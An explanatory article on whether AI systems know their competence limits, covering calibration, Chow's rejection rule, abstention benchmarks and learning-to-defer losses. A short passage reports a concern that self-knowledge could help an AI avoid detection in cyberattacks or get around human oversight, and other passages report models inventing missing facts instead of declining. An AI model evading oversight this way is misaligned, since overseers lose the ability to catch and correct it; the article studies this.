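# Whether AI systems know the limits of their competence and when to hand work over

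## What it means for a machine to know its limits

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. Suppose a company uses one to help maintain its website, and a customer reports that the login page rejects correct passwords. The agent can try to fix the fault or pass the report to an engineer. A successful fix saves the engineer a morning's work, but a failed attempt wastes time and computing, and may leave behind a patch that looks finished but does not work. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to succeed, so the agent needs some estimate of that likelihood to choose well.

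AI systems face this choice in many kinds of work because they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder to people. They can make up for their weaknesses by handing work to people, tools or other AI systems, if they can tell where those weaknesses are. Most of the research on whether they can tell comes from machine learning, but some of the main ideas come from earlier psychological studies of how people judge their own memory.

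### The competence boundary

The competence boundary of a system is the line between the tasks it can do to a stated standard and those it cannot. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (the quotation marks are theirs, and they leave open whether models are agents). To test such a claim, an evaluator has to settle what counts as success, how reliable the success must be, and under what conditions the model works. Because changing any of these moves the boundary, nobody can draw it by looking at the model alone.

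For the login fault, success might mean that the program's automatic tests pass, or that a senior engineer would accept the patch without changes. An agent can meet the lower standard and miss the higher one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 507 office jobs such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Their software inspects the company's records after the agent has finished. An agent fails if it tells the customer that the refund has gone through but leaves the record unchanged, or if it makes the refund but also alters an unrelated record.

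The number of attempts matters as much as the standard. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the arithmetic for an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. The agent has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of succeeding at least once in three tries, but about a 34% chance (0.7³) of handling three requests in a row without a mistake.

Both calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success, but real tasks vary more than that. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of their office jobs. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on about 52% of single tries. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the jobs, but all 20 times on only 11%. It therefore had mixed results on 78% of the jobs, so there seems to be no sharp line between the jobs it can do and those it can't. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models on a single try, had a smaller drop, from 66.5% on one try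 to 47.5% on all 20.

Which edge of the band matters depends on the job. A coding agent can often run tests after each try and keep the patch that passes, so one success in several may be enough. An agent that issues refunds needs to be right the first time, because a refund sent to the wrong customer is hard to take back.

A system's limits also depend on its tools. A language model cannot edit a file until someone wraps it in code that writes its prompts, runs its commands and feeds the results back. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this code a "harness" and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) accordingly scores each pairing of model and harness separately.

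Harding and Sharadin distinguish a lasting competence from the performance observed on a given day. In their example, a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability when he makes mistakes in a badly lit room. The decision to hand over work, though, depends on performance. An engineer gains little from knowing that the agent could have fixed a login page with a better prompt or a tool it lacks. A useful self-estimate has to cover the whole system under the conditions it will meet. A model that learned what it can do in one harness may well misjudge what it can do in another.

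### Monitoring and control

To know its limits in the sense used here, a system needs three abilities. It has to estimate its chance of success on a task. It has to rank tasks, giving higher estimates to those it will complete than to those it will fail. And it has to act on the estimate by keeping the task or giving it up. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Psychologists would call the first two "monitoring" and the third "control".

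Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, applied the terms monitoring and control to human memory. They split thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which holds a model of the work and steers it. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and updates the model. In control, the meta level starts, continues or stops an action at the object level. They compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control needs a separate monitoring component because, like speaking, it brings in no information. A student revising for an exam is monitoring when she judges that she has learned a word, and exercising control when she moves on to the next one.

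A coding agent has more options than the student. *Blind Spots* (2026) lists some of the decisions an agent should base on its estimated chance of success: how many turns to spend on a task, how much thinking effort to use, and whether to escalate, meaning to hand the task to a stronger model or a person partway through. An agent that passes every tenth fault to an engineer, whatever the fault, has control but no monitoring. The reverse happens when an agent writes "this patch probably fails" and submits the patch anyway, which Van Duijn and colleagues describe as a gap between knowing and doing.

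None of this requires the monitoring to be accurate. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer looks through and an optician can examine for distortions. They examined people's reports about themselves as the optician would, and this approach also suits language models. When a model gives 80% as its confidence, a researcher can check that number against the outcomes without first deciding whether the model has any inner experience of doubt. The word "metacognition" calls for some caution, because AI researchers often use it when a model simply reflects on its output and revises it, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*.

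Confidence, then, is a system's estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a given task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write it for agents as

P(agent succeeds on *t* | *I*)

where *t* is the task and *I* is the information available at the time of the estimate. For the login fault, *I* might be the customer's report alone, or the report plus a finished patch. In-advance confidence is confidence stated before the system attempts the task, and after-the-fact confidence is confidence stated once the system has produced its answer or finished its work. The terms come from Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, and they match a distinction that Nelson and Narens drew between prospective and retrospective monitoring. Only the in-advance kind can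 save the whole cost of a doomed attempt.

An agent can also revise its estimate partway through a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the chance that the whole task succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The chance that the current step is correct is harder to define, because a long task can usually be completed in many ways and often has no single correct next step.

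Letting a task go can also mean two different things. Rejection means declining to answer, regardless of who might take over. Deferral means passing the task to a particular party after comparing its likely performance with one's own. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical AI system that answers "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, which sends the case to a clinician. This is rejection if the system considers only its own uncertainty, and deferral if it also considers how likely the clinician is to get the case right. The comparison matters because a system that is poor at a task may still be the best one available.

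### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two agents each receive the same 100 faults and can repair the same 50. To keep the example simple, we ignore the wide band described above and assume that the agents either always or never repair a given fault.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, so a calibrated system succeeds on 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Agent A gives 50% confidence for each of 100 faults and repairs half of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. A manager can use that number to set aside engineers for 50 faults, but she can't tell from it which faults will need them.

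Agent B gives 95% confidence for each fault it can repair and 85% for each fault it cannot. Its average confidence is 90% against a success rate of 50%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Nearly all of the error comes from the faults it cannot repair, where its confidence should be zero. But if the manager lets Agent B keep the faults it rates above 90% and sends the rest to the engineers, Agent B keeps every fault it can repair and the engineers get every fault it cannot. Agent B has perfect discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

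The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of successes rated above each possible cut-off against the share of failures rated above it. The area under it is the chance that a randomly picked success was rated above a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half. Here there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one success and one failure. Agent B rated the success higher in all 2,500, so its AUROC is 1. Agent A rated both the same in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. An AUROC of 0.7 would mean that the success is rated higher in about seven pairs out of ten.

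*Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that AUROC depends on the ranking of the scores, not their absolute values. If Agent B had given 15% and 5% instead of 95% and 85%, its AUROC would still be 1. Overconfidence is therefore the easier defect to repair. Someone with a record of Agent B's past results can relabel its 95% as 100% and its 85% as zero, which makes the agent calibrated as well. No relabelling helps Agent A, because all of its faults have the same number, so any rule that uses only that number must treat them alike.

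Calibration still matters, particularly when the agent has to act by itself. If nobody has set the cut-off at 90% and Agent B follows the natural rule of handing over any fault it thinks it will probably fail to repair, it will keep all 100 faults and fail on half of them. The useful cut-off comes from outcomes on earlier faults, so 90% may no longer separate the faults it can repair from those it cannot if next month's faults are of a different kind.

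### Why the question matters

People who rely on AI have an interest in whether it knows its limits, because its failures are often hard to notice. Li and colleagues point out that many of the failed runs in their benchmark ended cleanly after a series of valid actions, with no visible sign that the job was undone. A company that cannot check every result needs to know which ones to check. Kaddour and colleagues describe an arrangement that many would like, in which low-confidence patches go to human reviewers and high-confidence patches skip review. They add that this becomes dangerous if the confidence is poorly calibrated.

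The answer also affects how much an unevenly capable AI could achieve. A system that is bad at some part of a job may still be able to do the job, depending on what help it can get and how well it uses that help. Suppose each of the two agents above has an engineer who can repair any fault but has time for only 50. Agent B hands over exactly the 50 faults it cannot repair, and together they repair all 100. Agent A has to choose at random. On average, it hands over 25 faults it could have repaired and keeps 25 it cannot, so the pair repairs about 75. The agents have the same skill and the same help, so the difference is entirely due to self-knowledge. If the 100 repairs were steps in a plan that needed every step to work, Agent B and its engineer would finish the plan, while Agent A and its engineer almost never would.

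For the same reason, better self-knowledge can also create safety risks. Barkan and colleagues consider an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack. One failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict and avoid its failures is more useful to the attacker. They raise a similar concern about an AI system that tries to acquire resources or get around human oversight. Failure would set the system back, so it benefits from knowing when not to act.

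## Declining to answer when unsure

The simplest way for a system to act on its confidence is rejection, which means answering when confidence is high enough and declining otherwise. For example, a machine that cannot tell a smudged 3 from an 8 can leave the character to a clerk instead of guessing. C. K. Chow studied how to set the confidence threshold in 1957, long before language models existed, for machines that recognise characters. His 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gave an optimum rule for rejection.

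### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs c_w and declining costs c_l. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while declining always costs c_l. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_w < c_l

which rearranges to

p > 1 − c_l / c_w

This is Chow's rule. In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the usual method is to estimate the probabilities from data and plug them into the formula, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes.

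In the login example, passing the fault to an engineer might take one morning of her time, and a bad patch might take four, because someone has to discover it, undo it and then do the repair anyway. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent with a 90% chance of success should go ahead, since trying loses only 0.4 mornings on average. At 60%, trying loses 1.6 mornings, so the agent should pass the fault on. If a bad patch took 20 mornings, the threshold would rise to 95%, and if it took no longer than passing the fault on, the agent should always try. Chow's rule uses a fixed number for the loss from passing the fault on, although that loss includes everything that happens to the fault afterwards, including any mistakes the engineer makes.

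An overconfident agent can follow the right rule and still act when it should decline. If it overrates itself by 20 percentage points, it states 80% when its true chance of success is 60%. Its rule is to act when its stated confidence passes 75%, so it acts whenever its true chance passes 55%. On a fault with a true chance of 60%, it loses an expected 1.6 mornings by going ahead, instead of the 1 it would lose by declining. The extra loss occurs only on faults with a true chance between 55% and 75%, because outside that range the inflated number leads to the same decision as the true one. For faults spaced evenly across the range, the extra loss averages 0.4 mornings each. An agent that receives mostly very easy and hopeless faults would lose almost nothing by being overconfident.

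Twenty points of underconfidence can waste just as much time. The agent would then hand over faults that it actually has a 75% to 95% chance of fixing, again losing 0.4 mornings on average. But an engineer who keeps receiving easy faults will probably complain, whereas a bad patch that looks finished may stay in the program for months.

If the overconfidence is always 20 points, the company can raise the cut-off to 95% and lose nothing. Overconfidence is harder to correct when its size varies. An agent might overrate itself on database faults but judge itself accurately on page layout, so any single cut-off would be wrong for one of the two. Separate cut-offs would work better if the company has enough past results for each kind of task to set them.

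Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose a machine reads 10,000 characters, and lowering the confidence cut-off from 80% to 79% makes it keep 100 more. Each of those has about a 20% chance of being wrong, so the change adds about 20 errors. Adding up the errors from each such step, starting at 100% confidence, gives the total without anyone checking an answer. This only works if the confidence is calibrated. If the machine's confidence is 20 points too high, those 100 characters contain about 40 errors, but the calculation gives only 20.

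### Trading coverage for accuracy

Chow's rule requires a number for how bad each kind of mistake is, and often nobody can supply one. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where someone would have to decide how bad one needless handover is compared with one crash. They start instead from an error rate that the user is willing to accept, and try to have the system answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

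The system has two parts. A predictor *f* gives an answer for every input, and a selector *g* either releases that answer or outputs "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs for which the selector releases an answer. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs alone. If the selector releases answers for 600 pictures out of 1,000 and 12 of those answers are wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 2%, regardless of how the predictor would have done on the other 400.

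Moving the cut-off changes both coverage and the error rate, and plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The two imaginary agents of the previous section can each repair 50 faults out of 100, but their curves are very different. Agent B ranks its faults perfectly, so its error rate is zero at any coverage up to 50%. Beyond that it has to take on faults it cannot repair, and its error rate rises to 33% at 75% coverage and 50% at full coverage. Agent A can only drop faults at random, so its error rate stays at 50% however often it declines.

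Geifman and El-Yaniv took an already trained image classifier and used its largest output value as the confidence score. The score only had to rank the images by how likely the network was to classify them correctly, so it did not need to be a true probability. They then ran the network on a labelled sample to find the cut-off that kept the most images while holding the error rate below the target.

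The error rate in a sample can be low by luck, so the procedure adds a safety margin. Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 kept images. Its true error rate may still be above zero, but if it were 0.7%, fewer than one in a thousand such samples would be free of mistakes. The procedure therefore compares an upper bound of about 0.7% with the target error rate. It also widens the margin slightly because it tries several cut-offs, and any of them could meet the target by luck.

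On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they set the cut-off with about 25,000 images and tested it on about 25,000 others. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. With the ResNet-50 network, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 2% while answering for almost 60% of the images, and the measured error rate was 1.9%. The network answered for 88% of the images with a 5% target and 38% with a 1% target. When only the first guess counted, it could meet the 2% target on 26% of the images.

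These image-recognition results are now outdated, but the method doesn't depend on the network, and its guarantee is mathematically proven. The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, although the procedure may then be unable to reach the target error rate while still answering a useful share of cases. For Agent A, no cut-off would bring the error rate much below 50%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv left open whether one could train the predictor and selector together, so that the network learns to do well on the cases it will answer. *SelectiveNet* (2019) did this. In one image experiment, its error rate was up to 26.8% lower than an older method's when both answered 75% of cases.

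### Confident errors

The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, roughly as if someone had shuffled all the images together and drawn the sample from the pile. A company that rents a ready-made classifier and applies it to its own pictures can't rely on that assumption, and neither can a hospital that replaces its scanner.

A small share of unfamiliar inputs can sharply raise a classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of the images it answers rather than declines. Then the source of the images changes, and one in ten of the images it answers is of a new kind, on which it is wrong half the time. Its error rate on answered images rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. The cut-off for declining has not changed, and the classifier gives no warning of the extra errors.

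Confidence sometimes falls enough on unfamiliar inputs for the selector to reject them, but the usual score gives no reason to expect this. The network's outputs are positive numbers that add up to 1, so it has to divide its confidence among the categories it learned. A network that has learned only cats and dogs will divide its confidence between "cat" and "dog" when shown a horse. If the horse's outline resembles a large dog's, "dog" may get nearly all the confidence.

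Researchers call a model's confident errors "unknown unknowns" and its low-confidence errors "known unknowns". *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied unknown unknowns in a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid those pages. Random checks rarely find such errors, because fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time both on pages with hate speech and on pages without it, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hate speech page that the classifier marked as harmless. Checking the pages with the lowest confidence finds more errors, but it leaves out the confident ones.

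Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to search the web for pages that would fool the classifier. A successful page earned up to 50 cents, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For comparison, they had people check a sample of pages drawn evenly from all levels of confidence. The classifier was wrong on 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the pages that the searchers submitted. In a quarter of the errors that the searchers found, it had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The searchers could see the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so the 27% reflects how well they searched and is a poor measure of how often the classifier fails in normal use. But the errors at 100% confidence show that the classifier had blind areas, and that people without access to its internals could find them.

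No confidence threshold catches an error that the system makes with full confidence. On the risk-coverage curve, such errors keep the error rate above zero even at very low coverage. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer these cases however serious a mistake would be, because p is close to 1. If a company raises its threshold after such an error causes harm, it will therefore send its staff more cases that the system would have answered correctly and still miss similar errors.

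Attenberg and colleagues also found that the errors tended to form coherent groups that the classifier missed entirely, such as unusual targets of hatred that its builders hadn't thought of. This is partly encouraging, because such a group can be included in the next round of training. But somebody has to find the group first, and the classifier's confidence didn't help with that.

### Language models that can say "I don't know"

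An image classifier either gives a label or withholds it. A language model can also hedge, answer part of the question or ask for a missing detail, so researchers first have to decide what counts as declining. They also have to distinguish declining because a question has no definite answer from declining because the model doesn't know the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. It contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Some questions rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some are school mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted necessary facts. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided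 a definite answer, for instance by pointing out what was missing.

The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference, although larger models usually do much better on ordinary tests. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

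Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. The two models gave more correct answers to answerable questions, but their rate of abstaining when they should was 24% lower on average. The rate also dropped in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. When a question left out a necessary fact, the models often invented it and carried on. When the researchers let s1.1 write more working, its accuracy rose but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Results for o1, another reasoning model, were mixed.

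The likely cause is that this training rewards definite answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested another model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Abstention improved in most settings while the model was learning from example replies and human preferences, but fell in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. If every problem in that stage has a solution, the model is never rewarded for recognizing an unsolvable one.

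The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which suggests that some of the failure is in control (acting on doubt) rather than monitoring (noticing it). *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Written doubts are weak evidence by themselves, however. The developers of s1.1 made it write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it also expresses doubt about good answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also counted more abstentions on answerable questions.

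The 24% figure is tentative because it comes from two pairs of models, now well behind the best, and from an automatic grader that matched human judgement 88% of the time. Abstention also rose in both kinds of model when the researchers added a prompt describing when to decline, with little increase in needless abstention. This suggests a default behaviour that instructions can partly change, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

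A vet could not answer without the dog's weight either, so questions of this kind reveal only a little about a model's own limits. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests those limits more directly, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, definite answer that an expert might know. The models work without search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident.

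A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining or giving a partly correct answer scores zero. The total runs from −100 to 100. Declining scores one point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores two points less, so Chow's threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. A model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 (high) answered more questions correctly but scored about −10 because it rarely declined.

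Scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra later led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* on the original questions with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among questions that a model did not get right. The table combines these figures, some of which are calculated from the others.

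| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Most of the improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.2 comes from knowing more. With perfect knowledge of its limits, Fable 5.2 would have declined every question it got wrong and scored 79. If it had never declined, and all its extra guesses had been wrong, it would have scored 58. Its actual score of 67 is a little under halfway between the two. A year earlier, on easier questions, Claude 4.1 Opus was about halfway between its own two extremes. A model that knows more can also guess more. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Claude Fable 5 but also more wrong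 ones, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two effects cancelled out.

Strong models do not have to guess when unsure, though. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by four points. On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of only 4%.

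A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had a rate of 1% on the original questions, which a model can achieve by refusing nearly everything. Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly not doing that, but it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so its score almost equals its share of right answers. Since it ranks below the top three, that share can be no more than about two-thirds, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. It may know fewer facts, or it may be declining questions that it had a better than even chance of getting right.

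## Deferring to someone who may do better

A rejection rule uses only the system's own chance of being right, but when somebody else will take over the case, their chance matters too. Suppose a program diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and can send any photograph to a dermatologist. On a dark mole, the program has a 90% chance of being right and the dermatologist has 95%. On a pale lump, the program has 40% and the dermatologist has 30%. With any threshold between 40% and 90%, a rejection rule keeps the mole and sends the lump to the dermatologist. If there is no need to limit the dermatologist's workload, the best policy is to send the mole and keep the lump.

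The table gives the average number of correct diagnoses from 100 such moles and 100 such lumps.

| Policy | Moles | Lumps | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program diagnoses everything | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Dermatologist diagnoses everything | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Rejection: program keeps the moles | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Best deferral: program keeps the lumps | 95 | 40 | 135 |

The rejection rule does worse than either the program or the dermatologist working alone, even though the program's confidence is perfectly calibrated and correctly higher for moles than for lumps. Better estimates of its own accuracy wouldn't help, because the rule lacks information about how good the dermatologist is at each kind of case.

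### The deferral rule

Researchers in this field use the word "expert" for whoever might take over a case. The expert can be a person or another model, and may be worse than the system on many cases. Let p be the system's chance of being right on this case, q the expert's chance, and c the cost of asking, measured in mistakes. If c is 0.1, ten requests cost as much as one wrong answer. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − p and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q + c, so the system should defer when

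q − c > p

If c is 0.1, the dermatologist's advantage of five percentage points on moles no longer exceeds c, so the program should keep both kinds of case. If c is zero but the expert has time for only some cases, the system should hand over those where q exceeds p by the most.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is equally good at everything. In the login example, passing the fault on takes up one morning of an engineer's time and a bad patch takes up four, so c is 1/4. If the engineer never fails, the agent should defer whenever its chance of repairing the fault is below 75%, the same threshold as before. If she repairs 90% of such faults, and her bad patches waste as much time as the agent's, the threshold falls to 65%. If she repairs half of them, it falls to 25%.

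The system can apply the rule without seeing everything the expert sees. A dermatologist can feel the lump or order a biopsy, while the program has only a photograph. But q is how often the dermatologist is right on cases that look like this one *to the program*, and the program can learn that from past cases.

### Learning when to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to defer when someone else may do better, and called this "learning to defer". In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They argued similarly that if a judge's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the judge less often on that group's cases. They also proved that rejection, in which a model can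 decline to answer, is the special case of learning to defer where the expert's loss is the same on every input.

One system had two outputs, a prediction and a decision about whether to pass the case to an expert. Its training loss combined the model's loss on the cases it kept with the expert's loss on the cases it passed on. The principle was right, but later researchers found this loss hard to minimise in practice.

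A simpler method is to train a classifier in the usual way, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two confidences on each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains how this can waste the classifier's limited capacity on cases the expert could handle. Its example has two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary between labels. A straight boundary works well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the expert is always right. If the classifier is trained by itself, it will probably compromise between the groups and do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral decision, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

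The quantity to minimise is the number of mistakes made by whoever answers. For one training case, Mozannar and Sontag write it as

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1]

Here x is the input, y the correct label, h(x) the classifier's label and m the expert's label. The system defers when r(x) is 1 and keeps the case when r(x) is 0. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The left product is therefore 1 if the system keeps the case and gets it wrong, and the right product is 1 if the system defers and the expert gets it wrong.

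Ordinary training can't minimise this count directly. A neural network learns through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The count jumps when an answer flips, but a tiny adjustment usually flips none, so there is no way to tell from the count which direction would lower it. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that this leads to the same decisions as minimising the count.

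Mozannar and Sontag built their surrogate by treating deferral as one more label. A network that chooses among K labels gets an extra output for "defer". It turns its K + 1 scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest share. The loss on one training case is

−log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_D

where s_y is the share of the correct label and s_D is the share of deferral.

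The term −log s_y is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is near zero when the correct label has nearly all the share, and it grows without limit as that share shrinks. The term with s_D counts only if the expert was right on this case, and it rewards a larger share for deferral. If the expert was wrong, only −log s_y remains, and deferral loses share because any share it holds is unavailable to the correct label.

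These pulls balance over many similar cases. Mozannar and Sontag show that at the minimum, each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, and deferral's share is q / (1 + q). On the dark mole, the program's best label gets 0.90 / 1.95, or 46%, and deferral gets 0.95 / 1.95, or 49%, so the system defers. On the pale lump, the best label gets 0.40 / 1.30, or 31%, and deferral gets 0.30 / 1.30, or 23%, so the system keeps the case. The deferral rule makes the same choices when asking is free.

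A surrogate loss is "consistent" if minimising it also minimises the true loss. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any pattern, and neither exists in practice. Consistency still rules out surrogates whose best solution would be the wrong policy.

### Two defects and their repairs

A user of such a system may want to know the probability q that the expert is right, for instance to decide whether to pay her fee. At the ideal minimum, s_D equals q / (1 + q), so q can be estimated as s_D / (1 − s_D). But the network can produce an s_D above one half, which makes the estimate exceed 100%. If s_D is 0.6, for example, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

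Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that estimates of an expert's accuracy often exceeded 100%. They simulated an expert on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The expert had a 75% chance of being right on five categories and a 20% chance on the others. The estimate of its accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. After they lowered those estimates to 100%, the remaining estimates still differed from the expert's real accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

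They fixed this by no longer making the outputs share a fixed total. Each output is instead a probability between 0 and 1 for its own yes-or-no question, such as "is this a cat?" or "will the expert be right?" The average error in the estimate of the expert's accuracy fell to 3.01 points, and the system was about as accurate as the old one or better. The new loss is also consistent. One drawback is that the probabilities of the labels no longer add up to 1.

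The other defect is more serious because it can lead to the wrong decisions. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied systems in which the classifier and the rule for deferring to the expert must both use straight boundaries. They constructed data on which some combination of classifier and rule, working with the expert, makes no mistakes, but none of the earlier methods they tested found a good combination.

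The 2020 loss can penalize a network for deferring when it should. Suppose the expert is right and the network gives deferral a 99% share and the correct label 1%. This is a good outcome, but the loss gives it a penalty of about 4.6, mostly because the correct label's share is so small. The lowest possible penalty, about 1.4, requires splitting the share equally between deferral and the correct label. A flexible network can learn the correct label for these cases without doing worse elsewhere, but a limited one may use its capacity on cases the expert already handles and fail on those where the network is needed.

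Mozannar and colleagues replaced the loss with

−2 log(s_y + 1[m = y] · s_D)

which adds the two shares together when the expert is right. The penalty in the example falls to zero, since either the correct label or deferral would give a correct result. If a perfect division of labour exists within the limited class of models, minimising this loss finds it, provided that the class allows all scores to be scaled up or down together.

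Finding that minimum can be hard. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, with straight boundaries, no fast algorithm can always find a pair even slightly better than coin-tossing, even when a perfect pair exists. Without deferral, finding a perfect straight boundary is easy if one exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Mozannar and colleagues also gave an exact method, but it works only for moderately sized problems.

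They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense, with a fully flexible model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. They also described a wider family of losses, some of which keep both guarantees when asking the expert has a cost. Both guarantees are needed because neither implies the other in learning to defer.

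### Several experts and model cascades

A system often has several experts to choose from. It should then subtract a penalty for using each expert's time from her chance of being right, and choose the option with the highest score, including keeping the case itself. Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of repairing a fault, a junior engineer has 80% and a senior engineer has 95%. If using the junior's time is as bad as 0.1 mistakes and using the senior's is as bad as 0.3, the three options score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, so the agent should ask the junior. On a harder fault, with chances of 20%, 40% and 90%, they score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, so it should go straight to the senior.

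*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proposes learning this rule with a network that has one extra output per expert. In the training loss, the term that rewards deferring to an expert has more weight when the sum of her errors and fee is low. The paper's losses are consistent, but they have the defect that Mozannar and colleagues found: when the class of models is limited, they can fail to find a perfect division of labour even if one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) fixed this defect for several experts. They also covered the case where the classifier already exists and only the choice between experts must be learned. In that case, their guarantees hold for two experts, and for more under further assumptions.

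The second case matters most for language models, since few companies would retrain a large model just to fit it to their staff. They can instead train a small router that sends each task to a model or a person. Developers can also train a language model itself to choose between solving a task and delegating it.
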